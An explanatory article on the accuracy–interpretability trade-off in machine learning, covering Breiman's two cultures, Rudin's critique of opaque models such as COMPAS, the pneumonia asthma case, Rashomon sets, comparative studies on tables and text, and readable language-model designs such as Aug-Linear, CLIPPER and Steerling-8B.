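# Accuracy and Interpretability in Language Models: What Is Gained and Lost with Opaque Prediction, in Education and Science

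## What the trade-off claims and where the idea came from

In machine learning, the accuracy–interpretability trade-off is a supposed conflict between how well a model predicts and how well people can understand how it does so. Statisticians argued about it long before today's chatbots, over models for medical records, court cases and air pollution. Large language models have made the question more pressing because they often predict better than simpler models, teachers and scientists have begun to use them, and nobody can fully explain how they produce their outputs.

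A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or next pieces of text. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, up to trillions of them in the largest models. To train one, developers cut a huge body of text into pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every position the network gives a probability to each piece that might come next, and the loss measures how badly it did. In its usual form, the loss over $N$ positions is

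$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the piece that actually came at position $t$. A piece to which the network had given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum; a piece at 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of text an algorithm works out, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss, and shifts the weight that way. A great many such steps make the finished model.

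No one chooses a language model's weights or assigns them meanings. In a simple equation for house prices, the coefficient on floor area is the price of one more square metre. A weight in a language model has no such meaning, because it contributes to predictions about grammar, chemistry and football, and its effect depends on the other weights. Someone with all the weights and enough time could redo the arithmetic for one prediction by hand, get the same output, and still be unable to explain it in a way a person could follow. Such a model is called opaque because people cannot understand how it gets from input to output, even when they can inspect every weight.

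### Opacity, interpretability and faithfulness

Secrecy can also make a model opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions too complicated for anyone to understand from functions that a company keeps secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it. Anyone can download a language model with public weights, but the model is still too complicated to understand. Many commercial language models are secret as well, and disclosure would remove only the secrecy.

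An inherently interpretable model computes with quantities that a person can read and check. Rudin prints one in full for the COMPAS task. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. What counts as readable varies with the subject, and Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition. A short list of conditions suits a table of facts about people but not the pixels of a photograph.

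An after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after training, such as fitting a small equation to the model's outputs. It is faithful if it describes how the model produced those outputs, which requires more than matching them. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record alone. Both correlate with race in American data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted an equation containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

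She also argues that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model everywhere would be the model and could replace it. But the argument proves only that an explanation must leave something out, and what remains may still be true. For example, "the grade did not depend on the essay's last paragraph" is a very incomplete account of a grading model but could be perfectly faithful.

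### Three claims under one name

People who assert the trade-off may have any of three things in mind:

1. Complex types of model generally predict better than simple types.
2. On the task at hand, the best model is an opaque one.
3. Forcing a model to be readable costs performance, if the effort spent on training stays the same.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. To test the general claim, a researcher runs many types of model on many datasets and averages the results. That average doesn't settle the question for a particular hospital or examination board, which needs to know the accuracy gap, the difference in predictive performance between the best opaque and the best interpretable model on the same task and data. An estimate of this gap is only as good as the work put into the interpretable model. To test the claim that requiring interpretability reduces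 accuracy, a researcher needs a controlled experiment that trains the same kind of model twice on the same data with the same computing budget, once with the constraint and once without.

A piece of elementary mathematics lies behind the claim about cost. Let $\mathcal{F}_2$ be all the models a method could produce and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the readable ones among them. Because $\mathcal{F}_1$ is part of $\mathcal{F}_2$,

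$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} \hat{L}(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_2} \hat{L}(f)$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the loss on the training data. A constraint can never improve the best achievable fit to data the model has already seen. The inequality leaves open how large the difference is, however, and on new data it need not hold at all, since a restricted model has less room to memorise accidents of the training set.

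In practice, too, one of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a team may build a readable model that is as accurate as an opaque one, but only after months of extra work.

### Where the idea came from

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the classic statement of the general claim, written by a statistician as a criticism of his own field. It divides statisticians into two cultures. The data modelling culture, 98% of the field by Breiman's estimate, assumes a form for the process that generated the data, such as a linear equation plus random noise, and treats the fitted coefficients as facts about nature. The algorithmic culture treats the process as unknown and judges a model by its predictions on fresh data. Breiman, who had worked as a consultant for thirteen years, sided with the algorithmic culture. He objected that conclusions drawn from a readable equation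 are about the equation's mechanism, so being able to read it doesn't help if it imitates nature badly.

Breiman's evidence came from ten datasets, on which he compared a single decision tree with a random forest. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that anyone can follow. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred varied trees and combines their votes. The forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

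This is respectable support for the general claim. It cannot establish that the best model for any of those ten tasks is opaque, because the only readable method tested was a tree-growing method from 1984. Rudin makes a similar complaint about a widely copied chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The chart's axes have no units, and it is not based on data.

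Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the result afterwards. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalled being unhappy on first reading with the priority Breiman gave to prediction. Pearl, who works on causal inference, cared about the difference between a model that describes data and a model of how the data came about. Researchers on a medical project in the 1990s had already encountered this difference.

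*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of risk factors. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, and guessing gives 0.5. The team also tested a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

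Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Using the rule to decide who needed a hospital bed could therefore have killed patients. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the rule too. They knew several ways to repair that fault, but they could not find out which other faults of the kind the network contained. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could change.

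A test on held-out patients would not have caught the error, since those patients had received the same intensive care. Correcting the asthma term would, if anything, have slightly lowered the model's score. The case therefore concerns more than how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. The model with the better test score could be less fit for the decision, and it took a person who knew medicine, reading a rule in plain words, to notice the error.

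Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that adds up one curve per patient characteristic and a few terms for pairs of characteristics:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $g$ converts a probability to the scale on which the terms add up, and each $f$ is a curve or heat map that a doctor can inspect. With 14,199 patients and 46 characteristics, the model had 56 terms and reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, 0.849 for another ensemble of trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma effect appeared again, along with two similarly suspicious patterns in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the case, says that the old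 network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule learner had missed it.

The readable model won on this dataset, but by less than 0.02, and the new comparison did not include a neural network. The original network had beaten logistic regression here by only about 0.02, which would put it roughly level with the readable model. The 2015 study did not use the other dataset, where the network had led by 0.09. The readable models also became harder to read as they grew. In a second application, to hospital readmissions, the same method produced more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important for each of three patients.

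Rudin turned the pneumonia team's caution into a general rule for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Explanations of opaque models may be unfaithful, and even a correct one may omit too much. For example, a map of the image regions that a network used can look the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". It is also hard to combine an opaque score with information that the model did not use. COMPAS scores do not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who is unaware of this cannot correct for it. Complicated models are also more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if typists get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms contain a mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). Rudin therefore considers a mandate that would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally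 well.

The mandate would have little effect unless such models exist, and Rudin says they usually do. She calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, citing her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, while reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again brought much larger gains. This is good evidence for tabular data with meaningful columns, where she makes her strongest claim, but it is also one practitioner's experience of problems she chose to work on. For images, she reports interpretable networks that are "approximately" as accurate as the ones they came from. She also grants that interpretable models can take far more computation and expertise to build, so she can be right that the best model need not be opaque even if an interpretable model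 built with the same effort is less accurate.

### Many good models

Her theoretical reason for optimism comes from Breiman, who noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many of the resulting equations will have errors within 1% of the best. He once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with nearly equal test error.

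The Rashomon set is the collection of all models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose training loss comes within a tolerance $\theta$ of the best model $\hat{f}$:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) shows that a big enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model if every complex model has a simple neighbour and the loss changes smoothly, so that neighbours perform alike. In the paper's toy example, 1% of 100,000 complex models are nearly optimal, and the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000. A sample of 526 is enough for the paper's performance guarantee to hold with 99% probability, because the chance that none of the 526 is nearly optimal is about half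 a percent. If only 0.1% of the complex models are nearly optimal, the sample has to be 5,156.

Nobody builds readable models by random sampling, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, and rule lists may cluster far from the good models for a given problem. The guarantee also depends on performance over the whole population, which no one can observe, so a practitioner cannot check whether it applies. In the toy case, "simple" means only that a model belongs to a smaller class, and such a model may not be readable. Even when a proof shows that a model exists, someone still has to find it, and the search for the best sparse model can be computationally intractable.

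Practitioners can run several unrelated algorithms and compare their scores. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) passes on the rule of thumb that if boosted trees, support vector machines, neural networks and logistic regression all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and a readable model is worth searching for. Where one family of models is far ahead, as deep networks are on images, the argument gives much less reason to search.

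Multiplicity can also be a problem for science. Breiman printed three five-variable equations to illustrate how models with nearly equal fit can differ, and no variable appears in all three. A researcher who finds one readable model in a large Rashomon set knows exactly how that model works, but can't conclude that the world works the same way, because other equally accurate models may support a different explanation.

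### Is the conflict an artefact of technique?

The philosophers Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that much of what looks like a moral dilemma between accuracy and interpretability is a matter of setting the problem up properly. They know of no proof that the two conflict, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict with each other. Such a proof would be hard to construct because accuracy has a precise definition, while definitions of interpretability shift with context. In their analysis, a genuine trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be met and a hard choice between them, in which neither option is better in every relevant respect. Good technical decisions can remove either condition. A model with meaningful features or built-in expert knowledge may serve both aims. In other cases, one aim plainly matters more. Their example is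 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its outputs are hypotheses for laboratories to check, so accuracy takes precedence for now.

The lack of a proof is a weak objection to the trade-off, because whether readable models predict worse on a task can be measured, and a gap that appeared in every serious attempt would be real without a theorem. The argument that better modelling can close the gap is stronger, and the pneumonia data support it. But Grote and Buchholz accept that better modelling works mainly on structured data, while machine learning brings its largest benefits on unstructured data. Their example from medical imaging, a network that compares parts of a mammogram with typical cases, comes "close to" the best accuracy, and they concede that calling it interpretable shifts the meaning of the word. In the case of AlphaFold, the choice is easy if prediction matters more,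 but understanding is still lost, and they themselves describe the costs of the trade-off in scientific discovery as glaring.

Grote and Buchholz also consider a more radical objection, that interpretability may not be worth any loss of accuracy. In some experiments, people understood an interpretable model's predictions better but made no better decisions. In others, they became overconfident in outputs that were obviously wrong. Grote and Buchholz treat these results with caution, which is reasonable because the participants were mostly students or online workers with no experience of the models. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, noticed the asthma rule because they knew what it meant.

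So part of the conflict between accuracy and interpretability comes from technique and can be removed with better features, better search and more patience. The size of that part has to be determined for each task. Grote and Buchholz leave language models out of the philosophical argument because it is unclear what accuracy means for them. When a model has trained on much of the internet, a correct answer may be predicted or simply recalled from its training data.

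## Simple and complex models compared on tables and on text

Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and a co-author at INSEAD compared readable and opaque models on 90 public datasets to find out how often the readable ones score lower. Every dataset was a table with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. The readable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven nodes, rules or coefficients, a limit based on psychological estimates of how much people can hold in mind. The opaque ones were random forests, support vector machines, neural networks with one hidden layer, and any tree, rule list or regression with more than 50 elements. The researchers trained each model on three quarters of a dataset and tested it on the rest.

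The best opaque model had a higher F1 score than the best readable one on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%), and the readable model did as well or better on the other 28. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Most of the gaps were small, but a few were very large, and on a few datasets the readable model scored much higher.

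The popular accounts of this study give a different result. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that a readable model could replace an opaque one "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the datasets, and INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) repeats the claim. Taken literally, this reverses the finding, since the opaque model was more accurate on nearly 70%. The claim could be defended if "without sacrificing accuracy" allowed for a small loss, but neither account specifies how small. The research supports the weaker claim that the loss is usually slight.

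The study's design also limits what can be concluded from its results. The seven-element limit is strict enough to exclude the pneumonia model, which has 56 terms. The opaque models did not include boosted trees, which are often the strongest method for tables. The researchers also picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which inflates the scores of both kinds, probably more for the kind with more candidates.

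They then trained readable models to copy the best opaque model's predictions instead of the original labels. On average, these copies were slightly more accurate than readable models trained on the labels, perhaps because the opaque model had smoothed out errors in them. So an opaque model can help train a readable one that is then used without it.

Researchers have long found only small gaps in accuracy between simple and complex models on tables. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand from more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model, related to the pneumonia model, on a large collection of tables. It ranked in the top third against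 29 other methods for predicting quantities and 32 for predicting categories. These ranks don't measure how far the model trailed the winner. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also points out that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many variables acting together.

### Telling a gap from noise

The size of a gap also depends on what is being measured. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle were worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The best opaque model led by about one point in overall accuracy on each task, with 89% against 88%.

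A school or tax office with limited staff cares more about accuracy on the cases it will act on. Bell and colleagues assumed that it could act on a quarter of all cases, and measured what share of the highest-scoring quarter was correctly flagged. For the students, the best opaque and best readable models tied at 77%. For the houses, the best opaque model reached 85% and the best readable one 78%, so an assessor using the readable model would waste about seven more visits in every hundred.

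With about a thousand students, a one-point lead in accuracy could easily be luck. Suppose one model gets 90% right and another 88%, each on its own sample of 1,000 test cases. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the difference, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.7 to 4.7 points. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference at all.

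Testing both models on the same 1,000 cases can give a sharper answer. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference, which depends only on the $b$ cases that the first model alone gets right and the $c$ cases that the second alone gets right:

$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The first model makes 100 errors and the second 120. If they share 90 of these, then $b = 30$ and $c = 10$, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, and the interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2, so the two-point lead is hard to attribute to chance. If they share only 12 errors, as they would on average if their mistakes were unrelated, the standard error is 1.4 points, the same as without pairing. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same hard cases, so pairing usually helps.

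Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. A different random starting point or sample of training data can also move a score by a point, so careful researchers train each model several times. They also put equal effort into tuning both models and don't use the test cases to choose between them.

### Do people understand the readable models?

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people found the readable models easier to understand. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student task and 168 who worked in real estate for the housing task. Each participant saw one readable and one opaque model, each with an overview of its inputs and their overall importance. Participants also saw the equation or tree diagram for readable models and, for some opaque ones, a chart from SHAP, an after-the-fact method that divides a prediction among the inputs. They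 then guessed the model's output for a new student or house and named the input with the greatest overall importance.

Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between readable and opaque models on either question. Participants rated the readable models as more confusing. Despite detailed instructions, people who saw a decision tree often named the input at its top as the most important even when it wasn't. The extra information seems to have hindered them.

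This result is a reason not to assume that people can understand a tree diagram without help, but it is weaker evidence that opaque models are just as understandable. With about 160 answers per group, the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The overview already contained the answer to the second question, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the wording misled some participants, who looked for the input that mattered most to the particular case. Neither question tested whether people could find a fault like the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, which a list of important inputs would not have exposed.

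### Why text is harder

Each column in these tables held something a person had already decided was worth recording, such as a student's absences or a house's floor area, so a readable model only had to weigh the columns. Text has no such columns, and the simplest substitute is to make one for every word and record whether the word appears. A linear model can then learn that "good" suggests a favourable review, but it will score "not good" by adding its scores for "not" and "good".

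Adding columns for phrases solves that problem, but there are far more possible phrases than any dataset can cover. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^3$, or a trillion, three-word phrases. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of these, and most of the phrases they do contain are rare. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, counted 39,597 three-word phrases in 2,313 sentences from financial news, and 91% appeared only once. A model that gives each phrase its own weight must estimate most of these weights from one sentence each, and it can learn nothing about phrases missing from its training data. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from other text that "dreadful" and "awful" mean much the same.

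Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared how accurately simple and complex models predict an Amazon review's star rating from its text. They took 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, with equal numbers at each rating, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models ranged from VADER, a readable word list with hand-written rules for judging sentiment, to BERT, a small language model introduced in 2018, in a version already trained to rate product reviews. Between them were logistic regression, naive Bayes, support vector machines and neural networks, each tested with three ways of turning words into numbers. The team also tried giving these models BERT's rating as an extra input.

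Atrey and colleagues ranked the models by readability, with a higher total meaning a less readable model. Twenty experts rated each type of model from 1 to 5 on simplicity, transparency and explainability. These ratings made up 60% of the type's score, and its number of parameters, relative to the largest model's, made up the other 40%. The researchers then added a score for how the words were represented: 0.25 for plain counts, 0.50 for counts that give less weight to common words, and 0.75 for Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of learned numbers. Logistic regression on weighted counts, with BERT's rating as an extra input, scores 0.22 + 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.72.

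VADER predicted the exact rating for 25% to 32% of the reviews. Logistic regression on weighted word counts reached 48% to 54%, and BERT reached 54% to 56%. BERT's lead over the regression was 5.8 points for phones, 5.2 for car products, 3.3 for video games and 2.0 for office products. Part of this lead may come from BERT's earlier training on other product reviews, which the regression lacked. Counting only exact matches is harsh, since most errors in the office-products results that the team examined were one rating away from the correct one.

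Accuracy generally rose as the models became harder to interpret, but not steadily. The neural network did worse than logistic regression in all four categories when both used Word2Vec, and logistic regression did better with weighted counts than with Word2Vec. Naive Bayes with Word2Vec reached only 28% to 36%, probably because it treats the learned numbers as independent of one another. For office products, the regression that also used BERT's rating reached 59.0%, compared with 55.8% for BERT alone.

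Some of the disorder comes from the readability score. Because BERT has 184 million parameters and the next largest model has about 68,000, the parameter term separates BERT from the other models but hardly distinguishes them from each other. Adding the score's parts also gives a neural network on weighted word counts a total of 1.07, making it less readable than BERT at 1.00, though few people who had to inspect both would rank them that way.

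### Language models that help build readable ones

Singh and colleagues used a language model to supply the knowledge of words that simple text models lack. They called their method Aug-imodels, for augmented interpretable models. The language model takes part only in training. One version, which the journal article *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (2023) calls Aug-Linear, works as follows:

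1. Cut each training text into words and short phrases.
2. Pass each phrase through BERT on its own, to get a list of numbers $\phi(x_i)$ in which phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. Add up the lists for all the phrases in the text.
4. Fit one list of weights $w$ that predicts the label from the sum.

Because the last two steps only add and multiply, the prediction can be split up again by phrase:

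$$g(E[y]) = \beta + w^{T}\sum_i \phi(x_i) = \beta + \sum_i w^{T}\phi(x_i)$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant and $g$ has the same role as in the pneumonia model. Each $w^{T}\phi(x_i)$ is a single number, so the model is a dictionary that gives every phrase a score. To classify a text, a program looks up the text's phrases and adds their scores, without calling BERT. The program can score a new phrase by running BERT once.

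On four standard datasets, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | Best other readable model | Aug-Linear | BERT trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 86.4 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 78.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 83.4 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Emotion in tweets | 89.2 | 89.5 | 93.6 |

The method roughly halved the gap on financial news and barely changed it on tweets. The last two columns are close to a controlled experiment, since both models use BERT and the same labelled data, but Aug-Linear has to score each phrase separately. That restriction lowered accuracy by four to six points. Singh and colleagues also reported that Aug-Linear beat GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. This is much weaker evidence, because GPT-J received instructions but no training on the task. On financial news it got 27% right, below the 33%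 expected from guessing among three labels.

When Aug-Linear classified the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT classified the rest, accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. A user could therefore trace the decision for half the texts with little loss of accuracy. But Aug-Linear's dictionary of phrase scores has tens of thousands of entries, too many to read through, and nobody can fully explain why a phrase gets the score it does from BERT's numbers.

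The second version, Aug-Tree, improves a decision tree. At each branch, the usual algorithm picks the phrase, such as "not good", that best separates the labels. GPT-3, a larger language model, then generates 100 similar phrases, and the algorithm drops any that make the separation worse. The branch checks whether a text contains any of the remaining phrases, such as "not good", "bad" or "poor". These trees were easier to understand but less accurate than the linear models.

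Later researchers have had language models write readable features for other tasks, including the scoring of students' answers, or write the whole classifier. CLIPPER, from Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, does the latter. A language model looks at up to 100 labelled examples and writes one rule as a short piece of code. The program checks the rule on all the training data and, if it helps, gives it the weight

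$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p + \epsilon}{q + \epsilon}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of positive and negative examples that the rule picks out, counted by their current importance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Examples that the rules so far get wrong then become more important, and the language model writes another rule. The finished classifier adds up the weights of the rules that apply to a case. Across the main tests on tables, the typical set had between about 5 and 14 rules, few enough for a person to read.

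When CLIPPER and SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999, both built each rule from 100 examples, CLIPPER's average error on seven tables with 1,200 training examples was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%. With 2,000 training examples, SLIPPER had the lower error when it could use all of them. The language model made a much bigger difference on five sets of messages and reviews. With 750 training texts and the same word columns, CLIPPER's error was 16.4% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%.

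To find where the advantage on tables came from, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of datasets, columns and categories with meaningless codes. They trained both versions on the same samples, ten times for each of eight tables. With the codes, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, a paired difference of 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.2. The language model had evidently been using what it had learned about the words in the column names, information that an ordinary rule learner ignores.

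Some of CLIPPER's advantage on text could come from the language model having already seen the older datasets. On a dataset whose labels appeared only after the model's training ended, CLIPPER still had the lower error, 6.9% against 8.4%, but the difference was smaller. These comparisons are with other readable methods, so they don't measure how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing CLIPPER's rules over a language model that classifies each text itself.

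## Two kinds of language model trained to be readable

Aug-Linear and CLIPPER transfer knowledge from a language model to something simpler. Two developers have instead tried to make the language model itself readable by constraining its training. Guide Labs adds a layer of named concepts just before the model's output. Researchers at OpenAI set most of a network's weights to zero, leaving few enough connections for a person to trace. Both also trained unconstrained models of the same type as controls.

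### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named, human-readable concepts that a model's prediction has to pass through. Koh and colleagues proposed the original version for classifiers in 2020. One part of the network estimates the concepts, and another predicts the label from those estimates alone. A bird classifier might estimate "red breast" and "short beak" before predicting "robin". No list of concepts covers everything a model needs to produce text on any subject, so later designs added a channel of unnamed concepts for the rest.

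Steerling-8B applies the idea to a language model with 8 billion weights. Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) described it in full later that year. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It is trained to fill gaps in text where a random share of the pieces is hidden, and in use it fills one block of 64 pieces after another. One reason for using diffusion is that the model is trained on text with blanks, so comparing a word with a blank is a fair way to estimate how much that word influenced the output.

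The model needed labelled text to learn named concepts, and no existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Guide Labs built its own. A language model tagged 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents, giving each passage 10 to 15 free-form tags. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and the language model named the groups that remained. These groups, together with some fixed lists for things like tone, gave 33,732 concepts. A smaller network then learned to assign the concepts and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

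Because a language model wrote the names, Madsen and colleagues checked whether people recognised the concepts. Nine annotators looked at 100 concepts, seeing only the words that were unusually common in the passages with each label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing where each came from. The generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and below 3 for the names of neighbouring concepts. So the generated names are good when the concept is clear, but a minority of the concepts may not be clear ideas.

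The concept layer sits between the network and its output layer, and works as follows:

1. For each position in the text, the network computes a list of 4,096 numbers, its state $h$. An ordinary model would pass this list straight to the output layer.
2. A small added network estimates from $h$ how strongly each known concept is present, as a number $k_i$ between 0 and 1. Every concept has its own list of numbers $K_i$, and the layer multiplies each list by its estimate and adds them up.
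3. Another small network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, with estimates $u_j$ and lists $U_j$. These have no labels, and training can use them for whatever the known concepts miss.
4. The layer subtracts both sums from $h$. What is left over is the residual, $\varepsilon$.
5. The output layer holds a list $W_y$ for every possible word $y$. It multiplies each part of the state by this list to get that part's contribution to the word's score.

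The score of a word is then an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^{\top} W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y$$

The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position, so the sum has at most 161 parts.

Suppose the model is filling a gap in a match report, and "goal" is one candidate word. In this invented example, the known concept "football" contributes 2.1 to the word's score, the known concept "sports results" 0.6, an unknown concept 0.4 and the residual 0.2, for a total of 3.3. Suppressing "football" lowers the score to 1.2. A word's probability is proportional to $e^{\ell_y}$, where $\ell_y$ is its score, so "goal" becomes about eight times less likely relative to any word whose score stays the same ($e^{2.1} \approx 8.2$). Anyone can calculate this from the contributions without running the model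 again.

The arithmetic would hold even if the concept called "football" had nothing to do with football. To tie the concepts to their names, Guide Labs added a penalty for estimates that disagree with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, not a particular word, so the training procedure combines the estimates $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ across the hidden positions $t$ of the passage:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

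Two positions with an estimate of 0.5 each give 0.75 for the passage. Other penalties encourage the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss, and discourage the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also drops the residual at random so that the model does not depend on it.

### How much the concepts explain

The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever is left over, and any other way of splitting $h$ would also add up. With all the parts in place, the output layer receives the same state as it would without the concept layer. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". That claim is too strong, because the model also uses unknown concepts and a residual. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual at a smaller scale, which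 made the model more readable by sending everything through the two groups of concepts, but performance fell so much that they kept the residual.

They report a concept contribution of 0.876 for Steerling-8B. To calculate it, they add the absolute values of the known total, the unknown total and the residual, then find the share that comes from the first two. In the invented example, the known concepts contribute 2.7 and the unknown ones 0.4, which gives 3.1 out of 3.3, or 0.94. The result would be the same if the known concepts contributed 0.4 and the unknown ones 2.7. The figure therefore shows that the residual is small, but not how much of the prediction comes from concepts with names.

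People can try to name the unknown concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports unlabelled concepts for British spelling, for typing errors and for the word "you" in six languages. The names are after-the-fact explanations, although the concepts are part of the computation.

A sceptic argued in the forum post *Steerling-8B* that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The concepts clearly do affect the output, because their contributions enter the score, but it is less certain that each one does only what its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The number given for its contribution would be correct, but the label would make it a misleading explanation. They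 had a language model rate how well each concept's name fits the words that the concept most promotes, and the average for Steerling-8B was 3.77 out of 5.

Guide Labs also tested whether strengthening a concept makes the model write about it. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, a language model scored the resulting text 1.25 out of 2 for the presence of the concept and 1.06 for quality. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt, which the team tried on an earlier version of the model, scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. In that version, about a third of the concepts never responded to strengthening, and Guide Labs had to add training specifically for it. Strengthening a concept also changes the state in earlier layers of the network, so a person cannot read its full effect off the final sum.

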